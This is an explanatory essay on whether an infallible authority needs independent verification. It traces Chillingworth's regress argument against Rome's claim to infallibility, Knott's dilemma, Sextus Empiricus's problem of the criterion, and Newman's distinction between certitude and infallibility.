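# Must an infallible authority be independently verified? Chillingworth's regress argument and the replies to it

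## What is the problem, and how did it arise?

An infallible authority is a person, institution or text that cannot be wrong about its subject. Churches have made the best-known claims of infallibility, and theologians and philosophers have long disagreed about what would entitle anyone to accept such a claim.

Suppose a traveller arrives in a town where people take every dispute to one adviser, and they tell him that she never errs. He asks how they know. If they reply that she told them so, a fraud would say the same. If they reply that a learned college examined her, he can ask how they know that the college did its work well. If they reply that her advice has always turned out right, he can ask who judged that it had. Unless they rely on her word, they must give him a reason that he can weigh without her help, using his own fallible judgment. In 1638 the English theologian William Chillingworth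 (1602–1644) turned this difficulty into an argument against the Roman Catholic Church's claim to be infallible.

An infallible source is one that cannot give a wrong answer on a stated subject. A source that has been right every time so far may just have been lucky, and an adviser who could not be wrong about medicine might often be wrong about law. Infallibility is a property of sources, not of single beliefs, so a man can be rightly certain that he is standing in his kitchen without being infallible about anything. The nineteenth-century cardinal John Henry Newman later based his reply to Chillingworth on this difference between certainty and infallibility.

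To assent to a proposition is to accept it as true. Moral certainty is assurance strong enough to act on without reasonable doubt, though error remains possible. Sweet (2024), in *William Chillingworth and the Origins of Anglo-American Philosophy of Religion*, quotes Chillingworth's illustrations of it. Judges are not infallible, yet they can be certain enough of the evidence to send a thief to the gallows. A traveller who often loses his way can still be sure that Charing Cross lies on the road from the Temple to Whitehall. Chillingworth thought it unreasonable to demand mathematical proof in matters that do not allow it. A proposition is self-evident if anyone who understands it sees that it is true without further proof. A standard example is that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. A regress is a series in which each proof needs a further proof of the same kind.

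The traveller could be asking whether the adviser is infallible, whether anyone in the town can know that she is, or whether the person who consulted her understood what she said. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. She might be infallible although nobody has any evidence of it, or the town might have impressive evidence and be wrong. She might also truthfully tell a man with a loaded cart that the bridge is safe, meaning safe on foot, and her infallibility wouldn't prevent him from misunderstanding her. Chillingworth separated the first two questions even for the Bible, which he accepted without reserve. In a remark that Sweet quotes, he held that scripture could be a perfect rule without anyone having yet shown us that it is. The regress begins with the second question, about what people can know, so it arises even if the adviser really is infallible.

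### The problem of the criterion

The ancient form of the difficulty comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic of the late second century. The philosophical schools of his time each offered a criterion of truth, a standard for telling true propositions from false ones. The Stoics relied on impressions so clear that they guaranteed their own truth. Sextus asked how anyone could pick out the right criterion. A person needs a reliable test to find out which propositions are true, but he needs some propositions he already knows to be true to find out whether the test is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* gives the old name for this problem, the "wheel".

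The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sextus Empiricus* reproduces Sextus's example of a man who looks at a portrait of Socrates but has never met him. However long he studies it, he cannot tell whether it is a good likeness, because he has nothing to compare it with. Sextus meant this as an objection to relying on the senses. Similarly, a townsman who has the adviser's answers, and no other access to the facts they concern, cannot tell whether the answers are true.

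Roderick Chisholm, the American philosopher who revived the problem in the twentieth century, saw only three responses to it. The "particularist" starts from some truths he thinks he knows and uses them to find a good test. The "methodist" (the term is unrelated to the church) starts from a test and accepts whatever passes it. The sceptic says that each needs the other's result before he can begin, so neither can begin. Chisholm held that all three beg the question, but he preferred particularism because it at least allows inquiry to progress. He complained that the methodist adopts a very broad criterion without any grounds. This complaint applies directly to anyone who first accepts an infallible authority and then learns from it what is true, since a rule that settles every question in its subject is about as broad as a criterion can be. Chisholm's list may be too short, since the Internet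 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers propose adjusting the test and the particular beliefs to each other until they fit, with neither coming first.

Sextus Empiricus also handed down a more general set of argument patterns, the five "modes" in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which lead to suspension of judgement. Three of them concern attempts to prove a disputed claim. The proof may need another proof, and that another, without end. It may depend on the claim it was supposed to establish. Or the speaker may stop at something he assumes without proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these are the only possibilities, because a chain of reasons either goes on for ever or stops, and if it stops, it stops either at the original claim or at another claim that nothing further supports.

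In the town, the chain never ends if the college vouches for the adviser, a royal commission vouches for the college, and so on. It runs in a circle if the adviser certifies the college that certified her. It stops if the townspeople take her infallibility as their starting point. Sextus raised three objections to stopping at an assumption. First, an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right. Second, even if the assumption is true, the speaker makes it look suspicious by assuming it when he should have proved it. Third, if assuming something is enough to establish it, he could have assumed his conclusion directly.

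Aristotle had considered the same three outcomes some five centuries earlier and chosen to stop at first principles that need no demonstration. Most philosophers since have taken his side. A self-evident starting point survives Sextus's objections, because an opponent who assumes its opposite has not understood it. But the objections do count against a starting point that intelligent people dispute, and intelligent people have always disputed the infallibility of any particular person or institution.

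A failed proof also leaves its conclusion neither proved nor refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so. A listener who sees how bad the argument is does not thereby come to suspend judgement about whether it will. Jonathan Barnes, a historian of ancient philosophy, reads Sextus as claiming that a person ought to suspend judgement if a defective argument is the only consideration anyone can offer. On that reading, the townspeople's failure to satisfy the traveller leaves him without a reason to think that the adviser cannot err, but it gives him no reason to think that she does.

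### When a regress does harm

An endless series can be harmless. Every natural number has a successor, for example, but no number gets anything from its successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Infinite Regress Arguments* contrasts this with a line of people borrowing sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who had borrowed it from Craig, who had borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the line is finite, Anne's sugar came from the last person in it, who ends up a bag short. If the line never ends, Anne gains a bag without anyone ending up a bag short. Each borrower can say where he got the sugar, but nothing explains how there came to be any sugar in the line at all.

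According to the philosopher Ricki Bliss, whether a series in which each member depends on another is objectionable depends on what it was supposed to explain. Bliss was writing about things that depend on other things for their existence, but the test also applies to testimony. Suppose the traveller wants to know only why a certain townsman believes in the adviser. "My father told me" is a complete answer, even if the father heard it from his own father, and so on without end. But if the traveller wants to know whether anyone in that line had a good reason, the same answer only moves the question back a generation, and an infinite line would move it back forever. People who offer an authority as the cure for doubt have promised to show where assurance comes from, and an account in which every guarantor gets assurance from another guarantor does not show that.

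A journal article also titled *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes two uses of such a series, which can refute a universal claim or show that a proposed solution never solves its problem. The traveller's questions can refute the claim that every trustworthy source has an infallible guarantor distinct from itself, provided that at least one source is trustworthy and that guarantors do not form an endless line or a ring. They can also show, without refuting any general principle, that doubts about one authority are never settled by appealing to another of the same kind, because the same doubt then arises about the next authority.

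### The search for a rule of faith

During the Reformation, Western Christians came to disagree publicly about the rule of faith, the standard for judging religious doctrines. Protestants said it was scripture, while Catholics said it was scripture and tradition as the Church interpreted them. Each side had to explain how it knew its own rule was the right one, and found this harder than showing that the other side could not justify its rule.

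Henri Estienne published the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus in Latin in 1562, and Gentian Hervet, a Catholic scholar who had attended the Council of Trent, published a second translation seven years later. Controversialists had used similar sceptical arguments before either translation appeared. The Italian Jesuit Robert Bellarmine, whose *Controversies* began to appear in 1586, asked how a reader could learn from scripture alone that the gospels of Mark and Luke are true and those of Thomas and Bartholomew false. Reason would suggest the reverse, since Thomas and Bartholomew were apostles and Mark and Luke were not. Bellarmine's solution was the authority of the pope. William Whitaker, a Cambridge Calvinist, replied in 1588 by attacking the foundations of the Church's authority. Neither man gave up his own claim to certainty. But the question "how do you know that your rule is the true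 one?" can be put to anyone who holds any rule, so it was a poor way to choose between two of them.

Sweet points out that all parties to this quarrel took God's existence and the truth of Christianity for granted, and asked how a Christian could be certain that a given doctrine belonged to the faith. The question mattered in practice in England, where Charles I's queen, Henrietta Maria, practised her Catholicism openly at court. Neish's *Reason, Faith, and Religious Unity* (2003) describes Jesuits seeking converts among the students and fellows of Oxford.

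Chillingworth was one of their successes. He was a fellow of Trinity College and a godson of William Laud, the future archbishop of Canterbury, when a Jesuit known as John Fisher persuaded him that matters of faith require an infallible living judge. Neish dates the conversion to 1628 and Sweet to 1630. Thomas Birch's biography, which opens the 1838 edition of *The Works of William Chillingworth*, prints a letter in which Chillingworth tried to convert his friend Gilbert Sheldon. He asked Sheldon whether it was not evident from scripture, the early Church Fathers and reason that "there must be some one church infallible in matters of faith", and whether any society other than the Church of Rome had a good claim to be that church. He was confident that Sheldon would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Fisher sent Chillingworth to the Catholic college at Douai, now in northern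 France. Laud wrote to him there with objections, and Chillingworth began to re-examine the question. He left Douai in 1631 and declared for Protestantism about 1634.

Chillingworth's letter to Sheldon contains the difficulty he later raised against Rome. In it he argues that there must be an infallible judge and that no church but Rome could be it. To check these two claims, Sheldon has to read scripture and the Fathers and use his own reason before he has any infallible judge to tell him whether he has read them correctly.

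Chillingworth got the chance to work this out when he joined a dispute that others had begun. In 1630 the Jesuit Edward Knott, whose real name was Matthias Wilson, published *Charity Mistaken*, which defended the Catholic view that Protestants cannot be saved unless they repent of their Protestantism. Christopher Potter, provost of Queen's College, Oxford, answered in 1633 with *Want of Charitie*, and Knott replied in 1634 with *Mercy and Truth, or Charity Maintained*. In Sweet's summary, Knott argued that Protestants had rejected the Church's teaching authority and so lost any reliable means of knowing religious truth, which left them in scepticism. Chillingworth began a reply in Potter's defence. Knott heard of it and in 1636, before it was finished, published a pamphlet against it that portrayed Chillingworth as a Socinian, a member of a movement that tested doctrines by natural reason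 and rejected the Trinity. Laud had three Oxford divines examine Chillingworth's manuscript, and they approved it.

The book was *The Religion of Protestants a Safe Way to Salvation*. Birch dates its publication to the end of 1637, and Sweet also gives 1637. Neish gives 1638, as does the preface to the ninth edition, whose editor had compared the first three printings. The two dates may be only weeks apart, since the English year then began on 25 March and "the end of 1637" could fall in what is now early 1638. 1638 is the better date on the printing evidence. The collected *Works* print each of Knott's chapters in full before Chillingworth's answer to it. The second pair of chapters discusses by what means revealed truths reach the understanding and what must decide controversies about them.

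A second edition followed within five months, and Jesuits began to publish replies. In 1638 Knott published *Christianity Maintained*, and John Floyd, another Jesuit, published *The Church Conquerant over Human Wit*, which catalogued what he took to be Chillingworth's contradictions. Knott's full answer, the 949-page *Infidelity Unmasked*, came out at Ghent in 1652. Chillingworth had died in 1644 as a prisoner of the parliamentary army in the Civil War.

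## What did Chillingworth argue?

Chillingworth and Knott agreed that God had revealed certain doctrines, that people had to believe them to be saved, and that the Bible was true throughout, according to *Chillingworth*, an 1865 *Saturday Review* essay by the English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen. Chillingworth also granted that whatever decides controversies of faith must be infallible in everything it puts forward as divine truth. If it could be wrong about one such thing, he wrote, people could give it only a "wavering and fearful assent" in anything. He thought scripture met this condition.

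Knott thought that scripture was not enough on its own, because someone has to settle which writings belong to the Bible, which translations are faithful and what the words mean. He argued that salvation depends on faith, Protestant faith depends on scripture, most people know scripture only through a translation, and a translation depends on the skill and honesty of men who can err. He concluded that everything in Protestant religion depended on fallible men. In his view, only a living judge who could not err would solve this problem, and that judge was the Church.

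### Knott's dilemma

Near the end of his second chapter, Knott summed up the case as a dilemma. Protestants either have infallible means of interpreting scripture or they don't. If they don't, scripture cannot give them an infallible faith or judge their controversies. If they do, they can settle every controversy of faith themselves, so they have set up a second judge beside scripture, although they say scripture is the only one.

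In section 149, Chillingworth answered by replacing "scripture" with "church" and "protestants" with "papists". Catholics either have infallible means of choosing the right church and interpreting its decrees, or they don't. If they don't, the Church cannot give them an infallible faith. If they do, they can settle every controversy themselves and have set up a second judge beside the Church. A Catholic may pick the wrong authority or misunderstand the right one.

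Chillingworth had raised the danger of misunderstanding earlier in the chapter. If the plain parts of scripture need a judge to interpret them, he asked, why don't a council's decrees need a judge too, and that judge's interpretations another, "and so on for ever"? He expected Knott to reply that a pope can explain an obscure decree. His answer was that the Holy Ghost can explain scripture whenever he pleases, and can speak so plainly at first that nobody needs an explanation. This answer is weak, because a puzzled reader can ask the pope which of two meanings he intended but cannot ask Saint Paul. The pope's reply may also be unclear, but the reader can ask again, and such exchanges rarely continue without end.

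Chillingworth claimed to have done more than turn the dilemma back on Rome, which would show at most that both sides faced the same problem. He said the dilemma was a sophism against Protestants but a demonstration against Rome. He answered its first half by arguing that the passages necessary for salvation are plain and need no interpreter, while honest error about the obscure ones is not dangerous. To the question of how a reader could be sure of understanding a plain passage, he responded by asking how Knott could be sure of understanding anything that anyone said. He added that Knott relied on certain passages of scripture to show that there was an infallible Church. Since Knott had to understand those passages without the Church's help, he could not deny that Protestants could understand others in the same way.

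Chillingworth replied to the second half that having the means to do something does not make a person unable to fail at it. A reader may have everything he needs to understand a text and still neglect it, just as a man may own a horse and not ride it. Chillingworth admitted that Protestants make themselves judges, but denied that they make themselves infallible ones. Judges in the English courts could also err, and they were still judges.

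The appeal to plain passages is the weaker of these two replies, since readers need to know which passages are plain and which doctrines are necessary. Stephen reports that Knott kept asking for a list of the necessary doctrines and that Chillingworth finally admitted he could not give one. Chillingworth held that the list varied from person to person, and that anyone who believed the Apostles' Creed, or the whole of one gospel, would believe everything on it and more. According to Stephen, he also held that an honest student cannot misunderstand a plain statement, because a statement he misunderstood would not be plain. That rules out any counterexample, but it does not help two honest readers who disagree about a passage that each finds clear. In Neish's view, Chillingworth never reconciled his belief that certain doctrines were necessary for salvation with his belief that no one could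 tell another person which they were.

### The regress

In section 154 Chillingworth moved from defence to attack. He made three arguments in about two pages without separating them, and a reader can accept some of them without accepting the others.

He began with what Rome asked of people. Protestants asked for moral certainty, enough to make a person obey the gospel. Rome, he said, told people that they could not be saved without an "infallible faith". The word here describes a belief and not a source, and it means an assent on grounds that exclude any possibility of error. The regress starts from this demand:

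1. The Roman Church requires people to believe what it proposes with an infallible faith.
2. To do so they must also believe, just as infallibly, that the Church is infallible.
3. They cannot rationally believe this unless they have an infallible means of knowing it.
4. They cannot infallibly know that this means is infallible except by another, and so on without end, unless they come to something "evident of itself".
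5. Catholic writers do not even claim to have come to anything of that kind.
6. So nobody can rationally give the assent that the Church requires.

Chillingworth left one premise unstated, that an endless series of guarantors provides no assurance. The example of the endless line of people borrowing sugar gives a reason to accept this premise.

The fourth step is the most open to question. Someone might have an infallible means of knowing a thing without knowing that the means is infallible, just as a child can have perfect eyesight before anyone has tested it. Chillingworth would presumably reply that such a person can't tell his own position from that of a confident man with a faulty means, so he has no right to say that he cannot be mistaken. He can be right without knowing that his means is infallible, but he needs that knowledge if someone requires him to exclude every possibility of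 error.

The word "rationally" in steps 3 and 6 also limits the conclusion to what a person can justify when asked. Chillingworth accepted that people can really believe things on poor grounds. Earlier in the chapter he imagined some Indians whom the missionary Francis Xavier had converted by the holiness of his life. They knew of the Church only through him, so their faith in it rested on their opinion of one man. Chillingworth thought it absurd to call them pagans for that, and he suspected that millions of Catholics and Protestants believed on no better ground than the word of their parents and teachers.

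Chillingworth made the same series of demands several times in the chapter. In section 25 he asked how the Church could assure anyone that it was infallible. It could not use scripture, since Knott had said that scripture cannot establish its own infallibility, let alone the Church's. It could not use reason either, since Knott had said that reason may deceive people in other matters, and so it may deceive them in this one. If the Church simply asserted its infallibility, the same question would arise about the assertion. He compared the Church's infallibility to Delos, the drifting island of Greek myth, because it had no rock to settle on.

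### Transubstantiation and the strength of the evidence

Chillingworth's example was transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. He asked why Knott believed it. Knott could only answer that God had revealed it, and that he knew this because the Church, which was infallible, said so. By the Church he meant the Christians who adhere to the pope. Chillingworth then asked why anyone should believe that this group was the infallible proposer of God's revelations. Knott would say that there were many reasons to believe it, which theologians call motives of credibility, and that these were not infallible but were "very credible". Chillingworth had just said that they would scarcely look probable on examination, but he let the description stand because he had no time to examine them there.

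The questioning ends after half a dozen answers. It doesn't run on for ever or return to its starting point, and it stops at evidence that Knott's own side considered less than infallible. So the example supports a separate argument, about how much assent a conclusion deserves:

7. Nobody owes a conclusion more assent than its premises deserve.
8. By the Catholic writers' own account, the motives for believing the Church infallible are only very credible.
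9. So it is only very credible that the Church is infallible.
10. So it is no more than very credible, and "perhaps somewhat less", that God revealed transubstantiation.
11. So the Church may ask people for "a moral and modest assent" to the doctrine, and not for an infallible faith.

Chillingworth had already applied the principle in step 7 to Christianity itself. In his first chapter he divided the case for the Christian faith into two premises. The first is that whatever God reveals is true, which he thought evident without demonstration to anyone who understands it. The second is that God revealed the articles of the Christian faith, for which he claimed only moral certainty. He said the conclusion cannot be more certain than the weaker premise, just as a river cannot rise higher than its source. He added a comparison that applies to every appeal to authority. If a man whose word I trust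 absolutely sends me a message through someone I trust less, my trust in the sender does not make up for my doubts about the messenger.

Knott could not easily reject this principle, because his own chain from salvation down to the translators works only if faith is no firmer than the weakest thing it depends on. He could still say that God, by grace, makes faith firmer than this. Chillingworth allowed that God's Spirit may give some believers "a certainty of adherence beyond a certainty of evidence", so that they hold to their faith more firmly than the evidence alone would justify. But he said this was a reward for people who already believed and obeyed, and that neither God nor man could demand it as a duty.

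The river comparison sets an upper limit on how credible a conclusion can be. A conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises can be less credible than any one of them, which is probably why Chillingworth added "somewhat less". He made the same point about absolution, the priest's forgiveness of sins. A Catholic who wants to know that his absolution is valid must assume that someone properly baptised the priest, that the bishop who ordained him used the right form and had the right intention, that this bishop was a true bishop, and so on back. Stephen quotes Chillingworth as concluding that it was next to impossible that "of ten thousand probables no one should be false".

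This argument does not show that the Church can err, or that people would be foolish to follow it. A townsman who finds it very credible that the adviser cannot err has an excellent reason to take her advice, but if he has nothing else to go on, he can't be more confident that her advice is correct than he is that she is reliable. Knott thought that relying on an infallible Church settled questions about the text of scripture better than comparing manuscripts and learning languages. Chillingworth replied in section 28 that Catholics escape uncertainty at the first step only to meet it at the second, because what they imagine to be a rock itself stands on a frame of timber.

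### Who examines the motives?

A person who offers evidence for an authority has to let his listener consider whether the evidence is good. According to Chillingworth, the listener must decide whether each motive for belief supports any church at all, whether it supports the Roman Church in particular, and whether it is sufficient. He must also ask whether other churches have equally good motives, and whether he has better reason to think that Rome does err than that it cannot.

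12. Anyone to whom the Church offers motives must judge whether they are sufficient.
13. To do that he must settle several disputed questions about religion.
14. If he can settle these, he needs some reason to think that he cannot settle others, and perhaps all of them.

Chillingworth's last step was to ask, "why not of others, why not of all?" He then made the stronger claim that anyone who examines these few questions properly must also examine all the rest. Cardinal Bellarmine had listed fourteen or fifteen "notes", or marks, for recognising the true Church, including agreement with the ancient Church. To apply this note, a person must find out what the ancient Church taught and what Rome teaches, then compare the two on every doctrine, including those nobody disputes. He therefore has to do the work he wanted a guide for before he can identify the guide.

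The stronger claim holds only for a test of that kind. A Catholic could leave this note out and rely on miracles, and an inquirer would then have to examine only the miracles. It could still be asked why a man who can judge miracles cannot judge the other matters, but there may be a good answer, since people choose doctors without being able to practise medicine. Stephen treated this argument and the river analogy as one. In his summary, each man must judge whether his judge is infallible, and so can never get beyond his own opinion. That overstates what Chillingworth had shown. The river analogy limits how confident a man may be, but he can still learn things from a guide that he could not have found out himself.

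A Catholic might hope to avoid motives altogether by arguing from need. God must have provided an infallible guide, since people would be lost without one, and only Rome seriously claims to be that guide. This reasoning had converted Chillingworth, and he had urged it on Sheldon. He answered it in a shorter discourse against Roman infallibility. The churches of Greece, England or Geneva could use the same argument if they chose to make the same claim. So could a man who wanted to be king of a republic. He would describe the advantages of monarchy and the evils of popular government, say that a loving God must have appointed some remedy, observe that no other was available, and conclude that the people must crown him. The argument also assumes that an infallible Rome is the only way to secure these benefits. Either reason establishes this assumption, in which case the whole case rests on reason,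 or the Church does, in which case it is vouching for itself.

### Certainty without infallibility

Chillingworth thought that fallible people can sometimes be certain. Knott had come close to denying this. Protestants held that the Church could err on points that were not fundamental, and they could not easily call it fundamental that scripture alone decides controversies. Knott argued that they therefore could not be certain of this rule, on which they based their faith. In section 160 Chillingworth traced this argument to the principle that a person who may err can never be certain that he is not erring, and he rejected the principle. He again used the examples of the judge and the traveller, and added the London carrier, who in the middle of the day, sober and in his wits, can be certain that he is on the road to London.

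The carrier could be wrong at midnight or after an evening's drinking. He can be certain without being generally immune from error, because his certainty comes from circumstances in which a man like him does not make that mistake. Chillingworth pointed out that Knott's opposite principle, that certainty requires infallibility, also created a problem for Catholics. They did not regard private men or particular churches as infallible even about fundamentals, so on Knott's principle the fundamentals of Christianity would be uncertain to them too.

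Chillingworth asked for no more than moral certainty partly for pastoral reasons. He feared that the faith of thoughtful people would be "cracked with too much straining". A man who has learned that his faith must be a different kind of belief from his belief in other histories may look into himself and find no difference. He may then give up believing altogether, or go on believing and be wretched because he thinks he doesn't. According to Chillingworth, God asks that faith be proportionate to the reasons for it, and accepts even the weakest faith if it leads to obedience.

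In section 162 Chillingworth allowed the Church a limited infallibility. Knott had reported that in 1633 divines at Oxford publicly defended the Church's authority to determine controversies of faith and to interpret scripture. Chillingworth agreed that the Church had this authority, but he distinguished it from infallibility. He also distinguished conditional infallibility from absolute. He held that the Church is conditionally infallible, as long as it follows plain scripture and universal tradition. If a heretic denied that Christ rose from the dead, for example, the Church could decide the matter with complete assurance and excommunicate him. In the same way, judges are "infallible while they proceed according to law", though nobody can be infallibly certain that they always will. An absolutely infallible Church either could never fail to decree the truth, whether or not it used the proper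 means, or could never fail to use those means.

An authority that is only conditionally infallible can err, so it isn't infallible in the ordinary sense. Anyone who correctly follows a rule that never leads to falsehood will get true answers, whether he is a schoolboy doing long division or a member of a church council. A person who relies on such an authority must still find out whether it followed the rule this time, and to do that he needs some access to the rule himself. Chillingworth was content with this because he thought the rule was plain. Knott had wanted a judge for people who could not apply the rule, and conditional infallibility does not give them one.

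### Did the argument hold only against Knott?

The regress appears to require infallible grounds for certainty, while the example of the London carrier appears to show that nobody needs them. Newman noticed this conflict when he attacked the argument for confusing certainty with infallibility. His note *On Hooker and Chillingworth* prints a correspondent's defence of Chillingworth, which consists of two lists of passages. The first lists places where Chillingworth separates certainty from infallibility much as Newman did, including section 160. The second lists six places where he does not. The correspondent marked four of these, but not sections 28 and 154, as *ad hominem* in the older sense of arguing from the opponent's own premises. Newman was willing to accept this explanation, but he left it to people who knew Chillingworth better to say whether it was right.

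The wording of section 154 supports the correspondent's general view more strongly than his marks do. Chillingworth says there that God does not require such unreasonable things of people and that Rome does. The demand for infallible faith is therefore his opponent's premise, and the regress cannot start without it. Someone who asked only for moral certainty that the Church is infallible could accept every other step of the argument without giving up their position.

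The best evidence on the other side is a sentence that Sweet quotes from a shorter paper against the Church's infallibility. Chillingworth writes there that no man can certainly believe anything unless it is evident of itself or he has a certain reason and "infallible ground" for it. This looks like a general rule about belief, and the carrier is a counterexample to it. But the paper begins from Rome's condition for admission to communion, which was belief without any doubt, and Chillingworth adds in a parenthesis that a "supposed certain reason" will do. With that addition, the sentence requires only that a man think his ground is infallible. The most likely reading is that Chillingworth directed the regress argument at people who demanded infallible faith and sometimes worded it too broadly.

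The other two arguments in section 154 were Chillingworth's own. He applied the rule about proportion to the Christian religion, to his own disadvantage, and he accepted that Protestants make themselves judges.

### Does universal tradition escape?

Knott asked in return how Protestants know that scripture is the word of God. Chillingworth conceded that scripture cannot establish its own authority. In section 155 he wrote that a written rule always needs the support of something else that is "either evidently true, or evidently credible". For scripture this was universal tradition, the testimony of the Christian churches of all ages back to the apostles. He used it to decide which books belong in the Bible. He consulted ancient manuscripts about disputed readings and people who knew the languages about disputed translations, as he would have for any other ancient book. Stephen describes this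 as historical evidence and thinks it the boldest part of the book, since it makes the authority of the Bible a conclusion of reason.

Chillingworth explained why such testimony deserves belief when he discussed the early Christian writer Tertullian. Tertullian argued that if the first churches had erred, they would have erred in different ways, so when many scattered churches taught the same thing, they had probably received it from a common source. Chillingworth accepted this for the age just after the apostles. But by his own day the ancient churches contradicted one another, so he thought nobody could still learn the truth by asking them.

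Chillingworth called universal tradition "credible of itself" and said that the authority of the Roman Church was not. This looks like a double standard, because he had told Knott to produce something evident of itself but accepted something credible for his own case. In section 24 he had argued that the Church's vigilance over scripture cannot be evident of itself, because many people do not believe in it. Tradition fails the same test, since many people, including Jews and Muslims, do not believe that universal tradition proves the Bible to be the word of God. His defence has to be that he required less of tradition. He described the early Church's testimony about the biblical books as a "highly probable inducement" that falls short of demonstration. He claimed less certainty for the books that some early churches had doubted than for those that none had, and he would not condemn a man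 who still doubted the disputed books.

Tradition also can't show by itself that God inspired certain books. It can show that the apostles wrote them, or that people reported certain miracles, in much the way that it shows that Henry VIII was king of England. But Chillingworth remarked that a man could believe everything in a book by Saint Augustine without thinking that God had inspired it. To argue for inspiration, he appealed to the miracles and to the goodness of Christian teaching, both of which an unbeliever can dispute. He said that without the goodness of the teaching his faith would be badly shaken.

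A more awkward difficulty comes from Chillingworth's own evidence against Rome. He cited many authorities to show that the ancient Church gave communion to infants for many centuries and thought it necessary for them, whereas the Council of Trent condemned anyone who said it was necessary. One must have been wrong, so the Church could err. But Chillingworth also thought the ancient belief was mistaken. In section 155 he admits that this belief and the belief that Christ would reign on earth for a thousand years had a better claim to be apostolic tradition than any other doctrine outside scripture, and that both sides rejected them. So a very old and very widespread agreement among Christians had been wrong at least once. Chillingworth could answer that this agreement did not reach back to the apostles, while the testimony for scripture did, but that is a historical claim that a person has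 to judge on the evidence.

A Catholic who asked only for moral certainty could defend the motives for believing in the Church in the same way. Chillingworth was willing to argue on those terms. He wrote that Protestants would yield to Knott in everything if Knott could prove the infallibility of his Church by a tradition as universal as the one for scripture.

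## Must a person be infallible to be certain that an authority is?

John Henry Newman thought a Catholic was entitled to much more than the modest assent Chillingworth allowed. *Newman on Infallibility* (Dulles, 1990) describes how Newman, as an Anglican, regarded the claim to infallibility as the source of all Rome's corruptions, and came to accept it as he joined the Roman Church. He replied to Chillingworth in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent*, published in 1870, the year the First Vatican Council declared the pope infallible. He was writing it between 1866 and 1868, while Catholics were quarrelling over that doctrine, according to *'The Grammar of Assent' (1870)*, a chapter of Wilfrid Ward's biography. But the reply would work equally well for a pope, a council or the adviser in the town. It takes up about four pages of the book's seventh chapter, which Newman Reader reproduces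 as *Certitude*.

### One proposition or a whole subject

Newman used "certitude" for something narrower than assent. People assent to most of what they believe without asking whether they ought to. A person reaches certitude when he has examined a proposition, found it proved, and accepts both the proposition and the judgement that he is right to accept it. Newman's three conditions for certitude are that it follows investigation and proof, brings a feeling of satisfaction and repose, and is irreversible.

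Certitude concerns one proposition, whereas infallibility covers a whole subject, including questions nobody has yet considered. Newman was certain of what he had done the day before, although his memory sometimes failed him. He was certain that two and two make four, although he often made mistakes in long sums. He was also certain that Victoria, not her father the Duke of Kent, was on the throne, and he didn't claim to be infallible because of it. He said that calling a belief infallible is like calling a deed immortal. On that usage, nobody could have the "infallible faith" that Chillingworth said Rome demanded, and the most any Church could ask for is certitude.

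It follows that a fallible man can be certain that the Church is infallible. Some people said that Catholics could not be sure of the Church's infallibility unless they first believed in their own. Newman replied that, if this were right, nobody could be certain that God is infallible without being infallible himself. No Christian could accept this consequence, and Chillingworth had thought it evident that whatever God reveals is true.

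The reply defeats that objection completely. A man with no ear for music can use tuning forks to establish that his neighbour has perfect pitch, and the townspeople don't need to be infallible to be certain that their adviser is. But believing that the Church is infallible commits a person to much more than believing that Victoria is queen. Newman described a convert who said before joining the Church that he believed all it taught, meaning what it taught at the time, and who left when it defined the Immaculate Conception, the doctrine that Mary was free from original sin from conception. Newman said that such a man had never believed in the Church's infallibility, because that belief covers whatever the Church will teach in future. It is reasonable to want better evidence for the Church's infallibility than for the queen's name, because a mistake about the Church could lead a believer into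 error on any question it answers, while a mistake about the name would do little damage.

### Newman's version of the regress

Newman quoted the regress from section 154 of Chillingworth's book and asked what an "infallible means" of knowing could be. He first defined it as a way of reaching a fact without the chance of mistake, then treated this as equivalent to a proof sufficient for certitude in the particular case, or "a proof that is certain". On this reading, the argument is that the Church's infallibility requires a certain proof, that proof requires an earlier certain proof, and so on for ever, unless the series ends in something self-evident. Newman concluded that nothing would then be certain except the self-evident, and he asked what would become of optics, chemistry, electricity and the science of motion.

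Newman's argument needs a small correction here. Chillingworth asked only that the series end in something self-evident. The theorems of geometry are not self-evident, but their proofs start from propositions that were thought to be, so geometry would meet this requirement. The sciences Newman named would not, because they rest on observation and on generalising from it.

His definition causes more trouble, because its two halves are not equivalent. Newman thought that a proof could be sufficient for certitude and still leave some chance of mistake. *Newman the Fallibilist* (Gage and Aquino 2023) quotes a paper in which he says that we do not lose our certitude by allowing that there is "a mathematical chance" that we are wrong. If an infallible means must leave no chance of mistake, then chemistry has none, and a chemist can admit this without giving up chemistry. If it is only a proof good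 enough for certitude, the regress never starts, but such a proof falls short of what Chillingworth said Rome required, an assent that excluded every possibility of error. Newman's appeal to the sciences is a good argument against anyone who makes that requirement, but it refutes Chillingworth only if he made it himself.

A correspondent's lists in *On Hooker and Chillingworth* later gave Newman reason to think that Chillingworth had distinguished certitude from infallibility, as Newman himself did. Newman remarked that accepting this reading would deprive the controversialists of his day of Chillingworth's authority, but he still held that the argument itself rested on "a great confusion of thought". If the correspondent was right, both men believed that fallible people can be certain. They would then have disagreed about whether Rome had asked for more than certitude, a historical question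 that Newman's reply does not address.

Newman had shown that a fallible person could be certain that the Church is infallible, but he had not proved that it is. According to Dulles, he consistently held that neither scripture nor history could prove the doctrine directly. His main argument was that God could be expected to protect a revelation given to all mankind, so a religion intended for all ages "must humanly speaking have an infallible expounder". Chillingworth had already answered a similar argument with his story of the man who wanted to be king of a republic. Newman used history mainly to test the doctrine. The "hypothesis" of infallibility would be refuted if a pope or council, acting as the oracle of heaven, had ever contradicted the Church's earlier pronouncements, and he satisfied himself that none had. But a body may avoid contradicting itself for centuries and still be wrong.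 In Dulles's summary, Newman's position also allows someone to say without contradiction that an authority is probably infallible. Someone who can say only that does not yet have certitude.

### Does assent come in degrees?

The distinction between certitude and infallibility does not answer Chillingworth's rule that assent should be proportionate to the premises, since a man who claims to be right about only one thing may still believe it more firmly than his premises warrant. Newman addressed the rule in the preceding chapter of the *Grammar* (*Assent considered as Unconditional*, Newman Reader), where he argued against the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke.

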